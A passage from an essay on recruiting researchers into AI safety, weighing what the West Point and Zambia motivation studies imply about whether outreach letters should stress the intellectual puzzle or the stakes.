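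The researchers didn't assign the cadets' motives, so cadets who reported both kinds may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their careers. Some may have been unsure why they were there and rated every reason highly. Other research on incentives is less discouraging: the psychologists Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford pooled forty years of studies in 2014 and found that intrinsic motivation still predicted performance when people also had incentives. Wrzesniewski doesn't want employers to abolish pay rises and promotions. "You don't remove the rewards," she told Yale Alumni Magazine in *Success and the single passion*.

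Even if the West Point result is entirely causal, it doesn't mean that a letter should leave out either the puzzle or the stakes. The cadets' internal motives included wanting to become good leaders, and Wrzesniewski notes that such cadets didn't necessarily love the work. By the same standard, wanting to prevent a catastrophe is an internal motive for safety research, because that is the purpose of the research. Curiosity about the problem is also an internal motive. The result would be a reason to worry about combining either motive with a large salary.

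A letter also can't give someone a motive just by mentioning it. A professor who is told that AI safety is both interesting and important may be strongly motivated by only one of these. Someone who is sent only the puzzle may have worried about AI for years, and so already have both motives.

The Zambia and West Point studies made different comparisons, which may explain why advertising a career brought in better health workers, while caring about a career went with worse results among cadets. Ashraf and colleagues compared groups recruited with two different posters, while Wrzesniewski and colleagues compared people the academy had already admitted. A career appeal could make some recruits less devoted to the work and still bring in enough able people to raise the standard of the whole group.
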